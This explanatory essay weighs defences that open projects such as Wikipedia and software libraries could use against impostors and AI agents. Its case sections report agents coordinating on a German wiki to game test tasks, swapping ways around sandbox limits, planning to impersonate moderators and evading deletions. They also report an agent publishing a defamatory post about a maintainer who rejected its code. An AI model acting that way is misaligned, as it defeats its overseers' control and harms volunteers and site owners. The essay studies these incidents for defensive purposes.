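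*Deny recognition*, an advice essay by Wikipedia volunteers, explains how to respond to abusers who want attention. Angry warnings, long debates about the culprit and pages listing their exploits all give them that attention, so the essay advises editors to undo the damage, block the account and make as little fuss as possible. This is hard to do consistently because moderators also need to recognise abusers who return. Wikipedia keeps pages on long-term abusers for that purpose, but such a page can serve as a trophy, and it also shows the abuser which habits to change.

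There is some indirect evidence that ignoring people deters them. Justin Cheng, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jure Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied comments on four news sites. People whose comments were voted down went on to write more, and their later comments were worse. People who got no response were the most likely to leave. But most of the people studied were ordinary commenters, and a committed troll might behave differently.

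*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Manoj Niverthi, Gaurav Verma and Srijan Kumar, 2022) examines 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which a banned user returned under a new name. The new accounts tended to resemble the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and the language they used. A program that compared accounts ranked a true pair above a false one about 97% of the time. Predicting at the time of a ban who would return was harder, and a program ranked a user who returned above one who did not 78% of the time.

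These results probably make ban evasion look easier to catch than it is. The pairs include only people whom Wikipedia identified, often because their new accounts resembled their old ones. For the same reason, we can't use the pairs to estimate what share of banned users return. Denying recognition would have done little about someone like Wifione, who returned quietly and spent years on useful work.

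### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) explains why a community can't solve this problem just by remembering who misbehaved. In their model, many players are repeatedly paired at random. Both do well if they cooperate, but each can do better by cheating the other. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can drop their name and return with a new one.

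If names were permanent, players could refuse to cooperate with known cheats, and the fear of that would keep most people honest. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can come back indistinguishable from a real newcomer, so the community can't treat him any worse than other newcomers. To deter cheating, it has to treat all newcomers somewhat badly until they have built up a good record, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

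For example, suppose someone gains 5 units by cheating once and has to pay 3 units in dues to start again. They make a profit of 2 each time they cheat and return. The dues have to be at least 5 to remove that profit, and honest newcomers have to pay them too. If 99 of every 100 newcomers are honest, together they pay 495 units to deter one cheat.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can produce much more cooperation if the community is large and people occasionally make mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, members could trust every newcomer but threaten to stop trusting all newcomers if anybody cheated. With mistakes, someone in a large community would soon cheat by accident, and the members would have to carry out the threat. An entry fee would let members trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people for whom joining is worth less than the fee.

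Entry requirements such as Wikipedia's 500 edits and 30 days deter cheats only if cheats find them about as burdensome as honest people do, and an operator with AI agents finds them less burdensome. If Wikipedia raised the requirement to 5,000 edits, the operator would still spend little, while most human newcomers would never reach it.

### A model of whether to try again

An attacker who has just lost an account has to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the value of success to the attacker, *c* the cost of making the attempt, and *s* the penalty if it fails and someone catches the attacker. If every failure ends in the attacker getting caught, it makes sense to continue while

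*pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

The left side is the average gain from an attempt and the right side is its average cost. An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, so a success costs *c*/*p* on average before penalties. Each success also comes with an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* failures, so penalties add *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose a company pays someone $30 an hour to earn a trusted role on Wikipedia. The work takes 700 hours, about what one commenter estimated for Eostrix, so the cost of one attempt, *c*, is $21,000. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs $210,000. Suppose an AI agent does the same work for $1,000, including occasional supervision, but succeeds only once in 100 attempts. Each success then costs $100,000, less than half as much, even though the agent is ten times less likely to succeed.

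If the role is worth $150,000 to the company, a human attempt brings in $15,000 on average but costs $21,000, so the company shouldn't try. An AI attempt brings in $1,500 on average and costs $1,000, so the company can expect to profit by trying again after each ban. The wage, the agent's cost, the value of the role and both success rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the agent succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, each success would cost $1 million on average, and the company would do better to give up. At the costs assumed here, the agent costs less per success than the human as long as its success rate is more than 1/21 of the human's.

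So far the example has no penalty, because losing the account costs the company nothing beyond the work already counted in *c*. Even a small penalty, about $510 per failure, would make the AI attempts unprofitable, because the operator would pay it 99 times for each success. Moderators could impose a similar penalty by using each account they catch to find others. The operator has spent roughly $500 on an account that is halfway through its preparation, so a ban that exposed two such accounts would be a large enough penalty.

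| Defence | Term it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring more edits or a longer wait | Raises *c* | Costs honest people much more effort than it costs an agent |
| Questioning candidates more closely | Lowers *p* | Takes up experienced volunteers' time |
| Limiting what one person in a trusted role can do alone | Lowers *V* | Slows down honest holders of the role |
| Using one caught account to find others | Raises *s* | Needs evidence that connects them |
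| Ignoring vandals | Makes getting caught less rewarding | Does nothing if the attacker doesn't want attention |
| Having the AI provider close the operator's account | Raises *s* | The provider has to find out, and the operator may switch to another |

Legal liability would also raise *s*, provided that somebody could identify the operator.

In the model, trolls are hard to deter because they enjoy the reaction when they are caught, which makes *s*, the penalty for getting caught, negative. If a troll gets 2 units of enjoyment from a furious response and loses 1 unit to the effort of an attempt, he will carry on even if he has no chance of leaving a lasting mark on the site. Denying him recognition raises *s* to about zero, so the attempt is no longer worth making.

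Real attackers don't know *p* and don't face the same *p* each time. Both the operator and the project can learn from each failure. The model also assumes that somebody judges whether an attempt is worth making, which was probably not true of the AI agents that took over a German wiki in 2026.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on timed tasks that required several rounds of web research. They began using the wiki to pass answers and useful links to other agents working on the same tasks.

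Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents made test edits to a practice page on one wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on another, DseWiki, on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started to clean up. For two weeks this may have looked like ordinary spam. On 16 June activity rose sharply, and agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of more than one a minute.

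Besides sharing answers, some agents tried to predict upcoming questions, and others kept pages that helped agents work out when their sessions were about to end, according to SiliconANGLE. Agents also exchanged ways around OpenAI's restrictions on their internet access. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that some posts discussed how to attack the wiki itself or impersonate its moderators. Impersonating a moderator would be a quick way to appear to hold a trusted role, but the agents seem to have wanted to do it for the same reason they did everything else, to keep the message board going.

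By 19 June agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet, and one posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page vanished. SiliconANGLE reports that on 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began to browse the site the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day, apart from one more burst on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

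OpenAI very probably stopped the agents, although it hasn't published the details. The moderator had been deleting their pages on and off for almost three weeks without driving them away.

News reports give several different figures for the size of the incident:

| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| About 13,000 | Edits to DseWiki in the week from 16 June |
| More than 15,000 | A lower limit for all the agents' edits to DseWiki |
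| About 17,000 | All the agents' posts on DseWiki |
| About 18,000 | The agents' posts on DseWiki and several other sites |
| More than 3,700 | Names the agents gave themselves |

SiliconANGLE reports 18,000 posts in total, 17,000 of them on DseWiki, whereas Ars Technica attributes all 18,000 to DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's version is more convincing because it names some of the other sites. None of these figures is a count of agents, since one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one. The reported length also varies, from six weeks to two months, mostly because some reports start with the first posts on DseWiki and others with the earlier tests.

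### How the public found out

OpenAI did not announce any of this. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised AI agents, and published their report on 4 September. They had to infer from the posts that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company later confirmed it. Three of the four also investigated the flood of packages at RubyGems.

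Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking for weeks and kept it quiet. The visits from OpenAI's network suggest that somebody at the company knew nearly 11 weeks before publication. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation.

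On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had treated misaligned behaviour as a research matter to describe in its publications, not as a security incident to announce. The company's staff may have thought of it that way, but the people who run a small wiki need to know who is flooding it, however the company classifies the behaviour. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

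The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had also received a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident.

### Persistence without malice

The agents on DseWiki were looking for test answers. They had no interest in the wiki's articles and didn't try to earn its moderators' trust, so the case is weak evidence about whether an agent could become an administrator. But it does show that agents can be very persistent without hating anyone or enjoying the conflict. The agents worked around the moderator's deletions as they would any other obstacle to finishing a task.

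Each agent's session was short, but the wiki served as the group's memory. An agent that started on 20 June could read what earlier agents had learned about the moderator and continue from there. The agents in AISI's hacking exercise likewise found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. A shared memory would help an operator who does want trusted roles to replace lost accounts, because a new agent could start with everything the banned ones had recorded.

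It is still unclear how the agents all settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they may have learned to use it during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned a high score. If agents that used the wiki scored better, later versions might have started out knowing where to look. Willison says he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny this. If he is right, blocking the agents' accounts would not have removed the habit, and only the developer could have trained it out of the model.

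The agents also had other sites they could use. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Other agents found access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to download public crime figures from an FBI site. Slade Byrd told Nolan that the agents "tried a variety of venues" and many approaches.

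A moderator who drives AI agents off one site may only send them to another. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that a group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, mostly with a handful of posts on each. The full extent of the activity is uncertain. Nobody has independently confirmed much of it, and the volunteers haven't linked most of the newly identified sites to any company.

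### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project had been receiving so much poor AI-written code that it required a human who understood the change to take part in every submission. When the agent sent a pull request to make part of matplotlib faster, Shambaugh closed it as a matter of routine.

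The agent then published a blog post about him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh recounts that the agent had looked up his past contributions and personal information to portray him as a hypocrite. It accused him of prejudice against AI and said he had rejected the code because he was insecure and afraid of competition. The post included some made-up details. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". It later published an apology but left the original attack online.

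Shambaugh then examined the account's activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break and published the attack about eight hours in, according to The Shamblog. No person works like that by hand, so a program was almost certainly doing the work, although a person could still have told it what to write. The agent kept submitting code to other projects afterwards.

Its operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder reports that he denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. He said he had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its code, he usually told it to respond without asking him. After the attack drew complaints, he told it to "act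 more professional".

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down if it was right. It contained no instruction to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said he didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had been pretending to be an AI. His estimates rely partly on the word of the anonymous operator, who had good reason to play down his own role.

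Shambaugh argued that reputation normally keeps people honest because they have to live with what others think of them. An agent can abandon its name, and its operator can copy the agent or rewrite its personality, so public disapproval has little effect on it. Shambaugh, the maintainer, has only one name, and future employers may search for it. The attack therefore threatened to harm him more for refusing the agent than the refusal had harmed the agent.

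That is a serious problem for a project that depends on volunteers who are willing to reject contributions. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how these agents worked and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Another volunteer might accept a doubtful change next time, or stop reviewing. TomWikiAssist's complaint against a Wikipedia editor put similar, if milder, pressure on the person who had blocked it. An operator who wanted a trusted role could use such attacks to wear down the people most likely to object, as human members of the mainland Chinese group reportedly did to their critics.

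### Switching off an agent

Ignoring a troll can work because he gets bored. Ignoring an agent that is trying to finish a task makes no difference to it, because it doesn't need an audience, but its operator might want one. Shambaugh suspected that MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack because he was too interested in how the experiment would turn out. If so, the publicity rewarded him, and denying him recognition might have worked.

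Unlike a troll, though, an agent can be switched off. The thousands of edits to DseWiki stopped within about a day of the first visits from OpenAI's network. MJ Rathbun's GitHub account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent had overlooked that option when it argued in a comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions.

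But the switch only helps if the person who controls it knows about the problem and wants to end it. OpenAI's agents had been writing on DseWiki for four weeks before they stopped. MJ Rathbun's operator used several models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh points out that some of these agents run open models on people's own computers, where no provider can intervene.

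An operator who is deliberately seeking trusted roles won't switch off his own agents, so the project has to ask the provider to cut off his access. The provider also faces the cheap-pseudonym problem, because a banned operator can try to sign up again under another name. But a new customer account may require a different means of payment, which is harder to replace than a username, and losing access could disable all his agents at once. In the model, that would be a much larger *s* than any wiki can impose. The project must first work out which provider to contact, though, and a careful operator would leave few clues.

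## What stronger defences would cost an open project

Most defences that hinder impostors also hinder honest strangers, who are far more numerous, so a small burden on each honest stranger can do more damage than the impostors would have done. The main proposals differ in who carries that burden.

| Defence | What it would stop | Who bears the burden | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring an account | Casual vandalism | People who would have made one quick edit | A before-and-after study of 136 wikis |
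| Restricting AI-written work | Careless use of AI, and agents that admit what they are | Honest people who use AI or write like it | Surveys of the rules, not of their effects |
| Proof that each account belongs to a different person | One operator with many accounts | People without documents, and those who fear their government | Mostly theory |
| A recommendation from an existing member | Strangers who send work in bulk | Newcomers without contacts | One experimental tool |
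| Limits on what one trusted person can do alone | A single impostor, or a thief with a stolen login | People in trusted roles | How past attacks worked |
| Duties on AI companies | Agents that run on the companies' systems | AI companies and their customers | The incidents of 2026 |

### When wikis began to require accounts

The best evidence on what a project loses by restricting who can contribute comes from wikis that stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 of them, all on Wikia (now Fandom), which hosts wikis on topics from video games to food. Administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it, apparently without announcing it, so editing without an account stopped suddenly.

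The researchers compared the eight weeks before with the eight weeks after on each wiki, allowing for whether the wiki was already growing or shrinking. They counted an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely.

| Weekly figure for a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that others undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
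| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting words | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

(The last row counts a word once for each later version of the page that still contained it, up to seven versions.)

The requirement cut the share of edits that others undid from about 6.7% to 2.4%, as the administrators wanted. But the typical wiki lost 208 good edits a week while getting rid of 34 bad ones, or about six good edits for each bad one. People who already had accounts also made over a third fewer good edits, although they didn't have to do anything new. Hill and Shaw think that edits by strangers, even poor ones, prompt regulars to work on a page. The rise in new accounts is doubtful, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the largest wikis.

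Results varied a lot, with kept edits falling on 86 wikis but rising on 50. Wikis that never chose to require accounts might also have reacted differently if they had. Still, Hill and Shaw cite an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study that found a similar loss, 25% to 30% of overall productivity, when a site asked people to register.

The figures allow a rough test of when such a gate is worth having. Let *G* and *B* be the numbers of good and bad edits before the change, and *h* the harm of a bad edit compared with the value of a good one. The requirement pays for itself if

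0.77*Bh* > 0.34*G*.

On the typical wiki, requiring an account to edit would be worthwhile only if a bad edit did about six times as much harm as a good edit does good, which is hard to believe when anyone can undo a bad edit in seconds. If AI agents made so many bad edits that they equalled the good ones, the requirement would be worthwhile even if a bad edit did only half as much harm as a good edit does good. But agents can register accounts, so the requirement would probably stop far fewer than 77% of their edits. Hill and Shaw accept that it could be worthwhile where a single bad act is extremely damaging, which is much more true of a backdoor in a software release than of vandalism on a wiki.

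### Rules on AI-written work

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 to restrict AI-written text, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. An earlier rule covered only new articles. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept those they have checked, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition, if they know that language well enough to check the result. Within a week, editors narrowed the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

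Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, justified it in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) by saying that an agent can run day and night and cause far more disruption than a person, even one who uses a language model. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the spirit of the rule but thought it too lenient.

German Wikipedia had already voted 208 to 108 for a broader ban. It covers discussion pages as well as articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach*. The difference matters for slow infiltration because the English rule covers only article content, and Eostrix made about 13,500 of its 22,000 edits outside articles. An AI-run account making such edits on English Wikipedia would break only the older rule that bots need approval.

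Software projects are more permissive. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 AI policies, 245 found in a search of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. About 83% allow or encourage AI in code contributions, and 15% forbid it. Two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing and testing the work, and nearly half require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

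LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), has one of the more detailed policies. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires every contribution to have a human author who attests that it is worth the time it takes to review. LLVM also forbids contributors to use AI on the simple problems it sets aside for beginners, because those problems are there to help people learn. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* reports that GCC, a major compiler, declines "legally significant" AI contributions and plans to review that decision in early 2027.

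An account that hides its use of AI can ignore all of these measures. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for fully autonomous agents to stop and to drop the project from their plans. This may work on an obedient agent whose operator has not told it otherwise. The agent TomWikiAssist obeyed text meant to stop it only once, before its operator apparently changed the code. The Wikipedian describes the real challenge as an agent that never announces itself and quietly edits one article at a time.

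A rule lets moderators remove a hidden agent more quickly once they have evidence, because they no longer have to argue about whether its work was any good. But that evidence is hard to get. Wikipedia's guideline requires more than a suspicious writing style for sanctions, which protects honest editors who write like a model but also protects careful impostors. Disclosure rules could even help impostors if reviewers look hard at work declared as AI-assisted and check the rest less carefully.

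A project can enforce rules on conduct without proving whether a person or an AI runs an account. The Python library Requests threatens to ban accounts that send pull requests in bulk "whether they belong to a human or not", and the coding tool Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three open at a time. These limits protect reviewers from too many pull requests at once, but they would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, which spread 103 pull requests over 95 projects. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, identified 12 strategies for governing AI in 67 prominent projects, so projects have more options than banning or allowing it.

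### Proving that each account belongs to a different person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets people show they are human without saying who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out how a system of them could work. They mention AI agents that infiltrate open-source communities under false personas as one possible threat, though they call that scenario speculative. For a wiki, the process would go like this:

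1. An editor goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows evidence that an AI system could not obtain by itself. This might mean appearing in person or presenting a passport.
2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then puts one on the editor's phone. It keeps as little information as it can.
3. When the editor registers, the wiki asks for proof of personhood. The phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the wiki that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
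4. The phone also produces a pseudonym for that wiki. One way to do this is to combine a secret number in the credential with the wiki's name, using a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The result is always the same for that person on that wiki, and different on every other site.
5. If the editor tries to open a second account, or to return after a ban, the wiki sees the same pseudonym and can refuse.

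The issuer does not learn where the editor uses the credential. The operators of two websites cannot tell that they share a visitor, even if they compare records with each other and the issuer.

All this assumes that AI cannot pass for a person offline and cannot break the cryptography. The second assumption looks less secure than it did in 2024, because AI has become far better at the mathematics behind cryptography. A project that adopted such a system now would need a way to replace the cryptography later.

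Personhood credentials would directly limit Sybil attacks. Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that nobody has to depend on a single authority. With three issuers and one account per credential, one person could hold up to three accounts, so the operator who needed 67 votes in the earlier example would need credentials from at least 23 people. Wifione's operator would have needed a credential from another issuer to return as Lourdes.

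A credential would do much less to stop one patient impostor. It shows that a person registered the account, but not that a person is doing the work, so an operator could register once and hand the account to an agent. If a real person was behind the Jia Tan account, they could have obtained a credential honestly.

Operators could also rent or steal credentials. If a website lets one credential verify any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots. They propose limiting how many accounts each credential can verify and making credentials expire or need regular renewal. In the earlier example, the company's average AI attempt brought in $500 more than it cost, so a credential would have to rent for more than $500 to remove the profit. Someone who never planned to edit Wikipedia might rent theirs out for much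 less. If a credential was stolen, its rightful owner could be banned for edits they never made.

Some honest people could not get a credential because they lack a passport or a suitable phone. Issuers would also have considerable power. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, or create them for people who do not exist and give them to its own operatives. Having several independent issuers would make it harder to shut critics out, but a wiki that accepted all of them would still be exposed to fake credentials from the least honest issuer.

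Editors living under repressive governments would take the greatest risk. If the system works as designed, their government cannot connect a credential to a Wikipedia account, but these editors could lose their freedom if it doesn't. Police who seized a phone might be able to use it to identify the owner's account. Adler and colleagues warn that a government which issues credentials may also be able to make websites hand over their records. Even in a free country, a newcomer whom moderators wrongly banned could no longer start again quietly.

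### Asking members to vouch

Vouching leaves admission to a project's existing members. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this called *Vouch*. He argues that the effort of understanding a project's code used to filter out most unqualified people, and that AI has removed this filter (mitchellh, 2026). As Willison (2026) summarised the idea, people cannot contribute unless someone vouches for them.

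A project that uses Vouch keeps a list of usernames in a text file. The tool can automatically close pull requests from anyone not on the list. A maintainer can admit a newcomer with a one-word comment, or block someone by "denouncing" them. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what everyone else may still do. Projects can also read each other's lists, so a contributor trusted in one doesn't have to start again in another.

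Sharing lists helps an impostor in the same way. Kai Gritun got code into 22 projects, and if one of them had vouched for it, every project that relied on that project's list could have let it in. Vouch also automatically allows anyone who can already change the project's code, so it doesn't stop an impostor who has become a maintainer. Projects can share denunciations too. Ghostty's policy invites other projects to use its public list of people who sent bad AI-written work, so one careless submission might count against a beginner in other projects for years.

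A newcomer who knows nobody has to persuade a stranger who hasn't yet accepted any of their work. The newcomer can introduce themselves in a discussion, but this favours people who write fluent, confident English, which AI agents do very well.

Newcomers were already finding it harder to get work accepted before Vouch existed. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 projects. In 2025, the acceptance rate for people who contributed only once was about 18% below what earlier trends predicted. Some of that drop probably reflects worse submissions, so it does not measure how many good newcomers projects turned away. But Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 people involved in open source, and concluded that projects tend to choose quick defensive measures. These save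 reviewers' time now but cut off people who might later have become reviewers.

### Limiting what one person can do

A project can also assume that some impostors will get in, and limit what anyone in a trusted role can do alone. This works equally well against humans and AI because nobody has to tell them apart. It also protects against people who steal a trusted member's login, as happened to Josh Junon.

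Two-person approval requires a second trusted person to agree before anyone can publish a release or take another dangerous step. A lone impostor has to deceive a colleague every time. Two impostors could approve each other's work, so picking the second person at random is safer. If two of a project's ten maintainers were impostors, each would have a one-in-nine chance of being paired with the other. A package with a single maintainer has nobody to give the second approval, and recruiting someone creates the kind of opening that Jia Tan used.

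Delays give others time to object before a sensitive act takes effect. They would help most against fast, easily noticed attacks such as Shai-Hulud. A week's delay would probably have helped little against the xz backdoor, because Andres Freund found it only after 34 days, by noticing its effects on a running machine. Delays also slow urgent security fixes. A project can make exceptions for emergencies, but attackers will then claim an emergency. A supporter of the xz release made a similar case to Debian.

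Roles that expire let a project regularly review the people who hold them. An agent can easily stay active, so a rule that removes only inactive accounts won't catch it, and a proper review takes time. If each of English Wikipedia's 411 active administrators had to win a new vote every three years, the community would have to hold about 137 votes a year, compared with about 23 requests for adminship now. It could reduce the work by reviewing only a random sample.

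Making it easier to remove people from trusted roles makes a captured role less valuable, because the impostor has less time to use it. Editors on Croatian Wikipedia complained for years while the administrators they opposed controlled the process, so a useful removal procedure has to include people whom the accused administrators cannot block. The procedure also needs protection against abuse, since an operator with many accounts could use it to remove honest administrators.

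Many software projects publish their programs in compiled form, which people cannot easily read, so users have to trust that the published program matches the public source code. Reproducible builds let people check this. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then compile the source independently and compare their copies with the published one. If a maintainer has secretly added something during compilation, the files will differ.

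Reproducible builds would have caught only some forms of the xz attack. Part of the malicious code was in the published source package but missing from the project's public code history, so comparing the two could have exposed it. The rest was in the public history, disguised as test files, and a rebuild from the published package would have reproduced the backdoor. Reproducible builds stop a maintainer from hiding code outside the source, but someone still has to check the source itself for malicious code.

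Newcomers would hardly notice any of these limits. The extra work falls on maintainers and administrators, who are already short of time. If a project adopts two-person approval without enough people, the second approval may become a formality.

### What AI companies could do

AI companies could do some of the detection themselves, because they may be able to link accounts that look separate to a project. Selena Deckelmann wanted AI agents to be identifiable. According to Greig, the Wikimedia Foundation also said that OpenAI must accept responsibility for monitoring and preventing such activity, because the burden now falls on everyone else, including smaller organisations.

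A company could make its agents identifiable by attaching a cryptographically signed label to every request they send. A website could check the label, then admit, slow down or refuse the agent. Adler and colleagues suggest people could also use personhood credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person. The website would not learn who that person was, but it could suspend their ability to vouch for agents if the agent caused harm.

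With a label, DseWiki's moderator would have known immediately whose agents were flooding the site. Labels would do little against an operator who runs an open model on his own computer and leaves the label off, because ordinary people's browsers would not carry one either, so its absence would not identify an agent.

Monitoring has similar gaps, since an operator can spread the work over several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Closer monitoring also requires companies to examine more of their honest customers' work. Disclosure is less burdensome, and OpenAI's September framework for reporting misalignment and the EU's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents mark some progress. But a moderator dealing with a flood needs the company to contact them directly.

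Liability would give companies a financial reason to do these things. At a US Senate hearing shortly before Greig wrote on 5 October 2026, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Such a law would have to set a value on volunteers' lost time and establish whether a company should pay when a customer deliberately used its model to deceive a project. It might also push deceptive operators towards open models. Greig also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Politico that people should accept some harm in return for what AI offers. People who receive the benefits can accept that more easily than the owner of a small wiki who has to clean up the damage.

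### Openness and gates

The argument for openness is that every trusted member began as a stranger. A project can see that an entry requirement reduces vandalism, but it can't see the good edits that people never make, so it is likely to underestimate what it loses. Some requirements can even make infiltration easier. Suppose 95 of every 100 newcomers are honest people and five are AI-run accounts. If a new requirement deters half of the honest people and none of the AI-run accounts, the AI-run accounts' share of newcomers rises from 5% to almost 10%.

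The first argument for gates is that a project that keeps accepting everything may lose its reviewers. Afroz and colleagues quote one mentor whose organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and another who said that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout. In January 2026, curl ended the programme that had paid for bug reports for six years. This defence was relatively gentle because it removed a reward for sending bad reports without requiring anyone to prove their identity.

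The conflict is smaller when a project puts its strictest checks just before the most powerful roles. English Wikipedia has at most a few dozen candidates for administrator in a year, so a demanding check at that stage would affect far fewer people than one at registration. But candidates are already hard to find, and some honest ones would decide not to stand if they had to go through the check.
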